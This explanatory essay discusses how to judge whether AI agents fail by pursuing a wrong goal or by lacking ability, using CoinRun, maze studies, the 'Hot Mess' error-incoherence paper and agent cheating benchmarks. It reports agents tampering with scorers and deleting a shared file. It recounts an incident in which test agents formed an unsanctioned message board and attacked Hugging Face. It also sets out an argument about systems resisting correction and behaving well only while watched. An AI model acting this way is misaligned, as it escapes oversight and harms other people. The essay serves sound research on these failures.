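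Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects so that both were visible, but the first agent they trained still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so invisibility did not fully explain the preference. When they trained many more agents, however, the colour preference also began to look like a result of what the agents could perceive. Computer images store red, green and blue separately, and yellow is red plus green. The researchers concluded that each agent learned to detect the line mainly through one arbitrary colour channel. On a black background, a pure green line does not appear in the red channel. An agent that relied only on that channel would always go to the yellow gem, and an observer could equally well say that it preferred yellow or that it could not see the line.

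Langosco and colleagues describe another mixed case. They rewarded an agent for opening chests, which used up one key each, and trained it in environments with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, including those it could not use. It also occasionally spent the rest of a run trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it already carried. This looks like a misplaced goal of collecting keys combined with a failure to tell a key from a picture of one.

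### Naming the outcome

The outcome clause must describe where the agent ends up, and ordinary runs may not provide enough evidence to write it. CoinRun levels end in a wall, so "reaches the end wall" and "goes as far right as possible" described the same events for the agent that ran past the moved coin. Langosco and colleagues separated the two descriptions by making the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it ran through it and continued right. If those runs were independent, the true rate of stopping at the wall is probably below about 2.6 per cent. A tester who had written "comes to rest at the end wall" would have to change it to "moves as far right as the level allows".

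Looking inside the agent would have suggested the wrong description of its behaviour. The training method used two connected networks, an *actor* that chooses moves and a *critic* that estimates how much reward lies ahead. Langosco and colleagues ran the critic on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. With the passable wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept running. An investigator who took the critic's estimates as a record of the agent's goal would have predicted that the agent would stop there.

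### Comparison policies in practice

The CoinRun agent often collected the coin after the researchers had moved it, so they needed to know how much of this was accidental. Three groups made the comparison in different ways, and their results don't quite agree:

- Langosco and colleagues estimated how often a policy that treated the coin as invisible would miss it. Their trained agent missed it less often than that.
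- Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten training seeds and 1,000 runs, and made the coin invisible to the trained agent. Its average reward was nearly the same as when it could see the coin.
- Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested an agent on 50,000 new levels. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, against 55.50 per cent for a crude policy that cycled at random between moving right, right and up, and right and down.

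A gap of 3.6 points over that many levels is unlikely to be chance, but it does not necessarily mean that the coin attracted the agent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the trained agent may simply have been better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends, and so passed more coins. They also saw it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. Their paper promotes a proprietary remedy, but this comparison does not depend on it. None of this measures the competence clause directly, because the unwanted outcome is reaching the end without the coin, and the 41 per cent of levels in which the agent missed the coin include some in which it died or got stuck.

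Success rates can also fail to show competence in a small maze. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used five-by-five mazes and allowed 500 steps, so even an agent moving at random usually reached one of the objects in time. But it took 96 steps on average, while a trained agent took 4. The competence clause allows "about as often at far lower cost" for this case. An agent that is quick in most mazes but gets stuck in the rest can have a median of 4 steps and a mean of 200, so a tester should report both, along with the share of runs in which the agent got stuck.

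The same researchers measured how often an agent touches an object by accident. They placed an invisible object in the maze with a yellow line, and agents heading for the line stepped on the object about 20 per cent of the time. They therefore counted 80 per cent as a full preference. Without this check, a reader might take an 80 per cent result to mean that the agent's preference sometimes changes.

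Monster Gridworld, a game used by Shah and colleagues, shows why a stricter comparison policy is useful. The agent collects apples for reward and can pick up shields against the monsters that chase it. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step runs, in which monsters were nearly always present, and tested it on 200-step runs. It kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step or 200-step runs picked up shields about as often as a random agent would once the monsters were gone, so collecting shields late in the game is probably not a by-product of playing it well.

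### Repeating the result

The maze results for colour and shape show why the neutral statement describes only one trained policy. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents by the same procedure, changing only the random seed, which set each network's starting parameters and its training mazes, and tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but several had no preference. When the line was green, many preferred the line and others still preferred the gem, while most of them navigated as well as before. In a later batch of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was both highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A neutral statement based on tests of that agent alone could have described it accurately, but it would have been wrong to expect the same behaviour from the other 511.

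Brown and Young (2026) tested consistency on a much larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 maze agents, each to reach one object or two different objects in succession. They then tested each agent 100 times on each of the 276 pairs that can be made from 24 objects, some of which had colours or shapes the agent had never encountered. They recorded which object the agent reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps. Recording the runs in which it reached neither keeps those failures from being mistaken for preferences.

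Brown and Young then gave every object a single score for each agent and used the scores to predict choices between pairs left out of the fitting. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of cases. Single scores could not predict choices this well for an agent with circular preferences, which would choose A over B, B over C and C over A. So the agents' choices were largely consistent even in situations that the training reward didn't cover. On average, shape affected choices more than colour did, the reverse of the earlier maze result, so neither pattern holds for such agents in general. Because the study had only one agent per training sequence, it can't show how much an agent's choices depended on its random seed.

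Two other results concern the training method. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the new agents were far less likely to run past it. In the maze, agents relied on location unless training had varied the cheese's position across quite a large region near the corner. Both experiments produced new agents, so they do not test the persistence clause, which concerns how one agent behaves as conditions change.

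For CoinRun, the list of conditions would include moved coins and the passable wall, and the behaviour persists under both. But in slides presenting the work, Langosco and colleagues give an example in which the agent's abilities failed when they changed the contrast of the images it received. Adding altered contrast to the list would make the persistence clause fail, much as dim light did for the invented lander.

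### The misleading partner

The agent that followed a misleading bot around coloured spheres meets the outcome clause even under the stricter standard, and the experiment's design is also relevant to the other clauses. Shah and colleagues also paired the agent with the expert bot and with one that moved at random, and ran each pairing in 100 generated worlds with five spheres. The designers never rewarded the agent for following itself, although they also trained its network to predict where its partner was. During training, the partner sometimes vanished partway through a run, and the agent learned to remember the order of the spheres and carry on alone.

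If the outcome is "visits the spheres in the partner's wrong order", the agent probably meets the competence clause, because a policy that moves at random would seldom reproduce the partner's route through a world full of obstacles. The average over 100 worlds doesn't show whether the agent meets the consistency clause, because the agent could have followed the partner in nearly all of them or only in most.

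The same agent with its view upside down is harder to classify than the label "capability misgeneralization" implies. Getting "stuck near the top of the map" is also an unwanted outcome, and a random policy would seldom stay there. If the agent ended up there in nearly every world, it could pass the first three clauses, but the paper gives no rate for this. A tester could move the agent elsewhere halfway through a run and see whether it returned. If it did, the neutral statement would apply to behaviour usually classified as incoherent. That would be reasonable, since an agent with an inverted view might be steering skilfully toward something that appears to be there.

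### Newer measures of goal-directedness

Researchers have since looked for finer measures than a choice between agent and device. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposed *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, which measures how well a supposed goal predicts a system's actions. MEG starts with a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a score. For every average score the system could achieve, the method finds the policy that achieves it while otherwise acting as randomly as possible. It then picks the policy that best predicts the system's actions and subtracts the accuracy of a random guess from that policy's accuracy.

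In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves toward it with probability 0.8. The best prediction also gives that move a probability of 0.8, so its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. A random guess gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible value for a choice between two moves.

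MEG also quantifies the requirement that the outcome be narrow. In a small grid with a cliff along one edge, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and measured the best policy for each size. The policy's MEG score for reaching the goal fell as the goal grew, because more policies do well at an easy task, so success is weaker evidence that a policy is directed at the goal.

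MEG has several limits when used in a neutral statement. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, so the tester still has to say which outcome occurs and whether anyone wanted it. If the chosen outcome is simply the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest score, as in the calculator problem. The score also describes behaviour only in the situations measured. Two nearly identical policies that differ in their first move may visit different parts of the environment and score very differently, so the persistence clause would need a separate measurement for each condition. Calculating MEG requires running other policies in the same environment, which is easy in a maze but may be impractical in a large or realistic setting.

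Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, measure goal-directedness without naming a goal. They ask whether a policy looks more like the solution to a randomly chosen reward or like a policy picked at random. They generated 10,000 small decision problems with ten states and four actions, solved half of them, assigned random policies to the rest, and trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart. The most informative feature was whether a policy chose actions that left the agent in the same state, which solved policies did less often. A tester might use such a classifier to find agents that deserve a closer look, but it doesn't identify an outcome, so it can't supply the outcome clause.

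Some philosophers doubt that any such score measures a property of the system. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine MacDermott's mouse in a maze with no cheese. Every route is then equally good for getting cheese, so wandering looks the same as pursuing it. They also ask how an observer could distinguish a goal, such as winning a tennis match, from a more detailed version, such as winning it by a certain margin. They conclude that these measures show only how well a formal model fits a system. The competence clause handles the first problem, because the comparison policies would do just as well as the mouse. The second problem remains, but it matters less for a neutral statement, which is not meant to identify the one true goal. "Moves right" and "moves right while avoiding monsters" can both be accurate, and a tester can report whichever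 is more useful.

None of these measures shows whether an agent fails to see the right action or does not want to take it, but two other lines of work come closer. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, warn that limited ability can make a system look as if it had no goal. They decoded a rough map of a grid from a language model's internal activity and compared the model's moves with both that map and the real one. A move that is wrong on the real grid but right on the decoded map would suggest a false belief. However, the model may not use the information that researchers can decode from it.

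*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures a system's relevant abilities, then compares its actual performance with what full use of those abilities would achieve. A score of 1 means that the system did as well as it could, even if it failed the task, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. This method could help distinguish an agent that can't find the moved coin from one that doesn't try. But to measure each ability separately, the tester needs a system that accepts different tasks. The CoinRun agent takes no instructions, so nobody can ask it to point out the coin.

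## Testing language models

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. A tester has to give it the same task many times to learn whether it keeps reaching the same unwanted outcome. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They asked whether capable models will fail by steadily pursuing goals nobody intended, or by being a "hot mess" whose actions further no goal.

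### Steady and scattered errors

The method rests on an old result in statistics, which splits a system's average squared error into two parts. The *bias* is the distance between the system's average result and the target. The *variance* is the average squared distance between its individual results and that average. Then

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

*Error-incoherence* is therefore the share of the error that comes from variation between runs. It is 0 if the system makes the same error every time and 1 if its errors cancel out on average. For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors. Statisticians usually apply the split to many models, each trained on different data or with a different random seed. Hägele and colleagues apply it to one trained model, which suits the neutral statement because that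 statement also describes a single policy.

Suppose four landers aim for a pad at position 0, and a tester records how far left or right of it each one lands.

| Where the lander comes down (invented data) | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 units to the right | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 to the right in nine runs out of ten, otherwise 10 to the left | 100 | 64 | 36 | 0.36 |
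| 10 to either side, equally often | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.1 to either side, equally often | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |

The first three landers miss by the same distance every time, yet their scores run from 0 to 1. The third lander could be steering even though it scores 1, because the calculation uses only the places where runs end. Suppose there is a red crater 10 units away on each side of the pad. The third lander might pick one at random at the start, correct for every gust on the way down, and land in the crater's exact centre. The agent-or-device comparison used on small trained agents is applied to one path at a time, so it could classify each of these flights as directed.

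Whether this lander passes the consistency clause depends on how the tester words the outcome. "Comes to rest in the right-hand crater" is true of half its runs, while "comes to rest on red ground outside the flags" is true of all of them. Error-incoherence doesn't capture the second pattern because it measures how far the runs land from their average position, which is the pad between the two craters. A high score is therefore a reason to look for a broader outcome that the runs share.

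### What the experiments measured

The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were among the leading reasoning models in the summer of 2025 and are now well behind the best. To study size, Hägele and colleagues used the Qwen3 family, whose largest member in the study has 32 billion parameters, and repeated some tests with Gemma3 and Llama3. They gave the models three kinds of task:

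- *Multiple-choice questions* came from GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge. Each model answered every question 30 times, with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and three answers for each set.
- *Coding tasks* came from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent repairs 500 reported faults in real software and unit tests check the result. Each model attempted the whole set 30 times, with a limit of 250 messages and one hour per task.
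- *Safety questions* asked, for example, how the model would respond to being disconnected or having its training objective changed. The models answered them 30 times, both with and without a list of options.

For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers also let the leading models give a probability for each option, so that an uncertain model did not have to pick one. Open-ended questions have no single target answer, so they could measure only how much the answers varied, which they did by turning each answer into a vector of numbers.

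Thirty samples per question can be enough to estimate a model's average over a question set, but too few to test the consistency clause, which concerns single starting points. When the researchers drew 100 answers per question from o3-mini, the averages over the whole set had settled by about 30, but they caution that this may not hold for single questions. A model that gives the same wrong answer in all 30 runs might still give a different one up to about 10 per cent of the time.

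On the coding tasks, error-incoherence is the chance that a fresh attempt would pass a unit test that the last attempt failed. Suppose a test passes in a share p of the runs, and a failure counts as an error of 1. The average error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so error-incoherence equals p. If a model scores close to 0, trying again will seldom help.

The fourth experiment used networks that the researchers trained themselves. They wrote a simple program that walks downhill in steps of fixed length to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface in four dimensions. The bowl curves 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another, which makes the lowest point awkward to approach. They recorded 20,000 walks of 4,096 steps each and trained networks of about 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict the next step from the current position. Each network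 then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Because the networks always chose their most probable output, two walks from the same point would be identical, so the variation comes from the starting points. The consistency clause covers both variation between starting points and variation between repeated runs from the same point, but researchers should report which one they measured.

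### Reasoning length, size and averaging

Hägele and colleagues' clearest result came from sorting questions by how long a model reasoned about them. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length for every model and on nearly every question set. On the coding tasks, it rose with the number of actions. It started lowest and rose fastest in o3-mini, while in o4-mini it started higher and rose less.

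Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. The researchers therefore compared answers to the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate. So in the coding tasks, long attempts failed about as many tests as short ones but were less likely to fail the same tests each time.

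The results on size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of both kinds on MMLU. As the models grew, their remaining errors became steadier on easy questions but more scattered on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call this last trend noisy. Llama3 was an exception on the hardest questions. In the bowl experiment, bias fell much faster than variance as the networks grew. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the correct objective before they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

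Averaging reduces the scattered part of the error but not the steady part. The researchers drew 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged the probabilities over groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to group size, as theory predicts. For the second lander in the table, averaging nine runs would cut the variance from 36 to 4 and error-incoherence from 0.36 to about 0.06, but the average would still be 8 units off. Averaging works for answers to a question, but as the paper also notes, an agent that has already deleted a file can't average that action with the ones it might have taken instead.

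Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the study, had explored the idea behind it in 2023. He had five acquaintances rank 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence and six others rank them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent generally seemed less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment and noted that the raters disagreed widely about coherence. He added that an entity can become less coherent and more effective at the same time, if its abilities grow faster than the share it uses consistently shrinks.

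### Objections and a reply

In the best-known critique, a forum post titled *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that a model with hardly any error can count as highly incoherent. The fourth lander in the table comes down a tenth of a unit from the centre of the pad and still scores 1. A unit test that passes in 999 runs out of 1,000 has an error-incoherence of 0.999, while a broken model that always gives the same answer scores 0. The score describes only the composition of the errors, so a tester should always report it beside the error rate.

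RobertM also thought the abstract was selective about model size, since in most of the experiments incoherence stayed the same or fell as models got larger. For Gemma3, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions. RobertM originally made a stronger claim but softened it after a commenter pointed to contrary results.

Another commenter called the length effect trivial, arguing that harder tasks produce more mistakes and mistakes are variance. But more mistakes do not automatically raise error-incoherence. If a test's failure rate rises from a tenth of runs to half, its score falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The score rises with difficulty only if another attempt would often avoid the additional failures.

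The structure of the questions is a more serious alternative explanation. A short chain of reasoning may justify only one or two of the options, while a long one can plausibly end at any of them. Long answers to the same question would then vary more even if the extra thinking did no harm. The researchers also found that error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4 when they gave the models a larger reasoning budget. Long reasoning is a good warning sign of scattered errors, but the experiments do not show that it causes them.

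Variation can also be deliberate. A third commenter observed that a perfect player of rock-paper-scissors chooses each move equally often, and that a good writing assistant offers a different story each time. Both would look incoherent to a tester who compared their individual choices.

One reader defended the link between scattered errors and a lower risk of skilful pursuit of a wrong goal. A very capable system with the wrong objective would know the best action for that objective and usually take it, so its failures should look alike from run to run, as they did in CoinRun. A system that drew a new objective at random each day would keep undoing its own work. On this argument, scattered failures are some evidence against a competent system with a wrong goal. The argument is reasonable for long projects, but a language model often starts each run afresh. It could pursue one aim in one run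 and another in the next without undoing its own work, like the lander with two craters. The reader eventually described the evidence about much more capable systems as extremely weak. RobertM added that a deceptive model might look scattered but friendly for as long as anyone was measuring it.

One of the paper's authors replied that the team agreed with some of the criticism and was working on an update. The author said that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The author distinguished this consistency from how few errors a model makes, and from whether the errors within a single transcript resemble each other. The author also accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

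The current versions include some of the promised changes. The abstract now uses "error-incoherence" in two places where it used to say "incoherence", though the sentence between them still describes larger models as "more incoherent". Hägele and colleagues changed their blog post more. They used to call the results "evidence" that future failures may resemble industrial accidents and now call them "a piece of evidence". They also narrowed the heading "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" to a statement about errors, and replaced a general warning about unpredictability with a paragraph on the limits of the framework. However, they still conclude in the paper that advanced systems will probably fail in ways that "do not correspond to pursuit of any stable goal". This doesn't follow from the score alone, as the example of the lander with two craters shows, because that lander always goes to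 red ground.

### Steady error from inability

RobertM's remaining objection is that steady error caused by a lack of ability is different from steady error caused by inclination. The smallest networks in the bowl experiment ended up far from the lowest point because they could not follow the path, and nobody would say they were aiming for a different point. Yet their error counts as bias, which the paper's opening illustration equates with misalignment.

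Both readings of the red-seeking lander describe the same landings, so a measure that leaves the cause open has to give them the same score. The complaint therefore applies to the labels rather than the formula. The term "steady error" describes the behaviour, but calling it "misalignment" judges its cause, as does concluding that the networks learned the right objective first. A tester can use the formula without making either judgement.

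The objection does succeed against the forecast. If the small networks' bias came from inability, it was bound to shrink as the networks improved, and its decline is little evidence of what would happen to an error that greater ability doesn't fix. Hägele and colleagues partly anticipate this by dividing bias further into a model's consistent departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what people intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, but worry that it would come to dominate in capable models wherever the training objective is poor.

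This limits what the study can contribute to a neutral statement. Error-incoherence is relevant to the consistency clause, but it can't show competence because it doesn't compare the model with other policies. A science quiz also contains few situations in which a model could reach a tempting wrong outcome instead of the intended one. Tests that offer an agent a shortcut are closer to what the persistence clause requires.

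### How often agents cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test reports the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 1.1 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 8.0 and 18.6 per cent of runs, respectively. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a rate of 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

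Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The agent may have thought that nobody needed the file, or it may have cared only about the space. The run counts as cheating either way, so the label doesn't decide between the two explanations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) takes a similar approach in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, where a model cheats if it leaves the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly forbid. AISI uses a language model to search the records for these actions and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the search may miss some.

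Other models can serve as comparison policies. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly 80 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra on the same scenarios, so cheating isn't simply a by-product of attempting the tasks. But the competence clause also requires some skill in reaching the outcome, and the cheating rate doesn't measure skill, since a cheat such as deleting the largest file in a folder takes very little.

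The published average is not enough to tell whether an agent meets the consistency clause. An agent with a rate of 8 per cent could cheat in 8 per cent of runs in every scenario, or it could always cheat in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others. Error-incoherence would distinguish these cases if the tester counted each instance of cheating as an error of 1. It would be 0.92 in the first case and 0 in the second. The second case would justify a neutral statement restricted to those two scenarios. According to Faisal, Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times. An agent that behaves well in all five runs could still have a true cheating rate of up to 45 per cent on that variant, so the test is better at ranking models than at showing that any one of them behaves well in a particular situation.

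How often an agent cheats can depend heavily on what it has already seen. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. With an empty record, 33 per cent of the agents cheated in the first round, compared with 94 per cent of those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed. An 80 per cent threshold would exclude the behaviour in the first condition but admit it in the second, so the neutral statement should list the record's contents among its conditions.

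Vaid then gave agents a new problem and an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen only an empty record. The effect of seeing a cheat evidently carries over to a new task, although 70 per cent would still fall short of the threshold.

Tests should also include a condition that explicitly prohibits the unwanted behaviour. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate fell from 33.0 per cent to 8.5 per cent under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the instructions seemed to increase cheating in four. The 1,518 runs amount to one per combination of model, task and instructions, so they can show how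 the average cheating rate changed but not whether any model cheats reliably on a given task.

Some readers treat such rates as a guide to more serious situations. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) repeats in its headline the claim that low-stakes cheating indicates worse trouble where the stakes are higher. This is a claim about whether the behaviour persists, and a tester could check it by running the same scenarios with higher stakes. A rate from ordinary tasks doesn't establish it, because an agent might become more or less careful as the stakes rise.

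### Agents that left their test environment

The stakes were much higher in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark and a large group of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI gave two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, six days on its premises and more than a thousand full transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found.

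The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them came to share an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 later took part in the attack. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had a task that was impossible because of a mistake in the test.

The incident easily satisfies the outcome clause. If the agents had simply failed their tasks, no other company would have been broken into, so the result was worse than complete failure and meets even Barnett's stricter standard. The attack also took skill that an idle or random policy would lack. But Wijk and colleagues report that the group reached milestones its members could not have reached alone. The competence clause may therefore hold for hundreds of connected agents but not for a single one, so the statement has to name the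 group as the system under test.

Measured consistency depends heavily on the choice of starting points. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was gathering pace quickly joined it. About 58 per cent of all the agents that ever used the board joined, as did at most a few per cent of all those that OpenAI launched. Each figure is accurate for a different set of starting points, so a report might specify the set, as in "Among agents that were active on the board during the attack, more than 90 per cent joined it." However, the agents influenced each other, so the 533 cases are not independent trials, and the whole incident is closer to a single run when treated as a test of the group.

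A single incident can't satisfy the persistence clause either, because nobody reran it with solvable tasks, a different benchmark or no message board. Activity against Hugging Face dropped once many runs had ended and the attack had produced little that helped with the scoring. The drop doesn't show whether the same agents would have continued under other conditions.

The agents' written reasoning suggests both a wrong goal and a mistake. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined anyway, partly from a general inclination to help their peers, which points to a goal. The main motive seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and much less to steal correct answers. The agents' false belief that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers also played a part, which points to a mistake. The neutral statement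 can record the break-in, the group and the rate of joining while investigators continue to argue about how much the goal and the mistake each contributed.

### Abilities that a model has but does not use

Whether a model could have done better is a separate question, which *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* addresses with tasks in a simulated world of blocks. To estimate what full use of a model's abilities would achieve, Everitt, Gârbacea and their colleagues tested each part of a task on its own and simulated the whole task from the results. The score is then

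goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (full-use result − random result)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every reading has a random error of about 10 per cent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tower of two random blocks averages 16 centimetres, and that the model's measuring skill should let it average 17.6, but it actually averages 17.2. Its score is its actual gain over random choice divided by the expected gain, which is 1.2 divided by 1.6, or 0.75. A score above 1 would mean that the testers had underestimated its abilities.

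Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in the spring of 2025, using three to five blocks and running each task 30 times. In some tasks the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while the environment replaced a fifth of their actions with random ones and interrupted them with passages from Wikipedia. Most models did not fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat, and each model scored fairly consistently across tasks. All eight models are now old, so these results are more useful for illustrating the method than for judging current agents.

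Models commonly fell short by taking too few measurements. A single reading of an 8-centimetre block is typically off by 0.8 centimetres, while the average of 16 readings is typically off by 0.2. Models that measured a block carefully when that was the whole task often stopped measuring too soon when it was the first step of a larger task.

A result like this helps a tester rule out the simplest kind of missing ability, because the model has shown that it can measure a block. It doesn't show that the model was unwilling to measure, although Everitt and colleagues describe the shortfall in those terms. The model may not have recognised that careful measurement mattered for the tower, or it may have been unable to keep track of several steps at once, which separate tests of each step would miss. A tester could check the first possibility by stating in the larger task that the result depends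 on accurate heights. If the model then measured as carefully as it did in the separate test, it had probably overlooked the connection. If it still stopped early, it could have been either unwilling to measure or unable to keep track of the steps.

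## Checking whether the argument for danger still holds

Most arguments that skilful failure is dangerous assume that the system has a wrong goal. A system with a goal can look for new ways to reach it and has a reason to get around anyone who interferes. A neutral statement attributes no goal, so anyone who uses one has to check whether each step of the argument still holds without that assumption.

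### The argument in six premises

Versions of the argument differ, but most of them include these premises:

1. Training fits more than one goal, so a system can score well and still learn a goal that nobody intended.
2. Some systems with such a goal stay competent out of distribution.
3. Competent pursuit of a wrong goal can do more harm than breakdown.
4. More knowledge or ability will not correct the goal, and may help the system pursue it.
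5. The system will find new means to its goal, including gaining resources and resisting correction.
6. It will behave well while its developers are training or watching it, because it knows that they would otherwise change it or shut it down.

The argument's conclusion is that a very capable system of this kind could cause a catastrophe that its developers neither foresee nor stop. If we don't decide between a wrong goal and a missing ability, the first three premises still hold almost unchanged. The fourth has to be tested case by case, the fifth needs an extra clause in the neutral statement, and the sixth holds only in part.

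### Competent failures that training permits

Stated without reference to goals, premise 1 is that several policies can score equally well in training and behave differently elsewhere. Shah and colleagues found an example in Gopher, a language model that learned a task from ten worked examples in its prompt. Each example was an expression with exactly two unknown values, such as x + y − 3, and the model had to ask the user for both before answering. It then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none it asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?" The examples fitted both "ask for each unknown value" and "ask at least one question before answering". Premise 1 holds whether the model was aiming to ask a question or mistook 6 for an unknown.

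*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves a formal version of premises 1 and 2 together. It uses two utility functions, U and Ũ, to score outcomes. Training rewards U but not Ũ. In every training situation, the same policies are optimal for both, but in at least one situation outside training, every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly on U. An agent that is competent at Ũ everywhere will therefore do as well as possible on U in training, then fail competently in the new situation. The proof assumes that training may produce any capable agent that is optimal in training, so it shows that such a failure is possible but not how common it is. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments have a similar limit, since they designed many of them to display the failure and the results therefore reveal little about its frequency.

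The proof also affects the persistence clause. The agent in the proof has a correct model of the environment, apart from the utility function, and the paper argues that competence across a wide enough range of changes nearly guarantees such a model. If so, a false belief could hardly explain the agent's failure, and a persistence clause with an unlimited range would come close to deciding by itself between a wrong goal and a missing ability. The lander's five test conditions are far from enough for that.

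Premise 2 becomes the claim that some of these policies meet the competence and consistency clauses outside training. The CoinRun agents that ran past the moved coin are evidence for it. If advanced models mostly fail incoherently, as Hägele and colleagues expect, fewer policies will meet the clauses, but the premise requires only that some do.

Premise 3 requires only a comparison of scores, and the agent that followed the misleading partner did worse than an idle one would have. However, the premise doesn't specify how much worse a competent failure will be. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which examines the case for catastrophe sceptically, gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. On common definitions this system is misaligned, yet nobody would expect it to end civilisation. The outcome clause helps because it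 requires the tester to say how bad the outcome is, and it prevents anyone from treating a poor score in a simulated landscape as evidence of catastrophe.

### Would knowing more help?

Barnett was right that the lander will not correct itself, but the lander is a poor test of premise 4. It has no memory and learns nothing after training, so it would keep flying into craters whether it has the wrong goal or lacks an ability. Whether more ability would help depends on which ability an engineer chooses to improve.

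A better camera would make the lander more likely to end up in the red crater. In the invented trials, dim light kept it out in most runs, and a camera that could still pick out red would presumably remove that obstacle. Adding a flag detector would change nothing if the lander's rule still responded to colour. But suppose the engineer had built the lander from a labeller, which marks patches of ground as pads, and a pilot, which flies to whatever the labeller has marked. If the labeller had learned to go by colour, retraining it to use flags would fix the failure without any change to the pilot.

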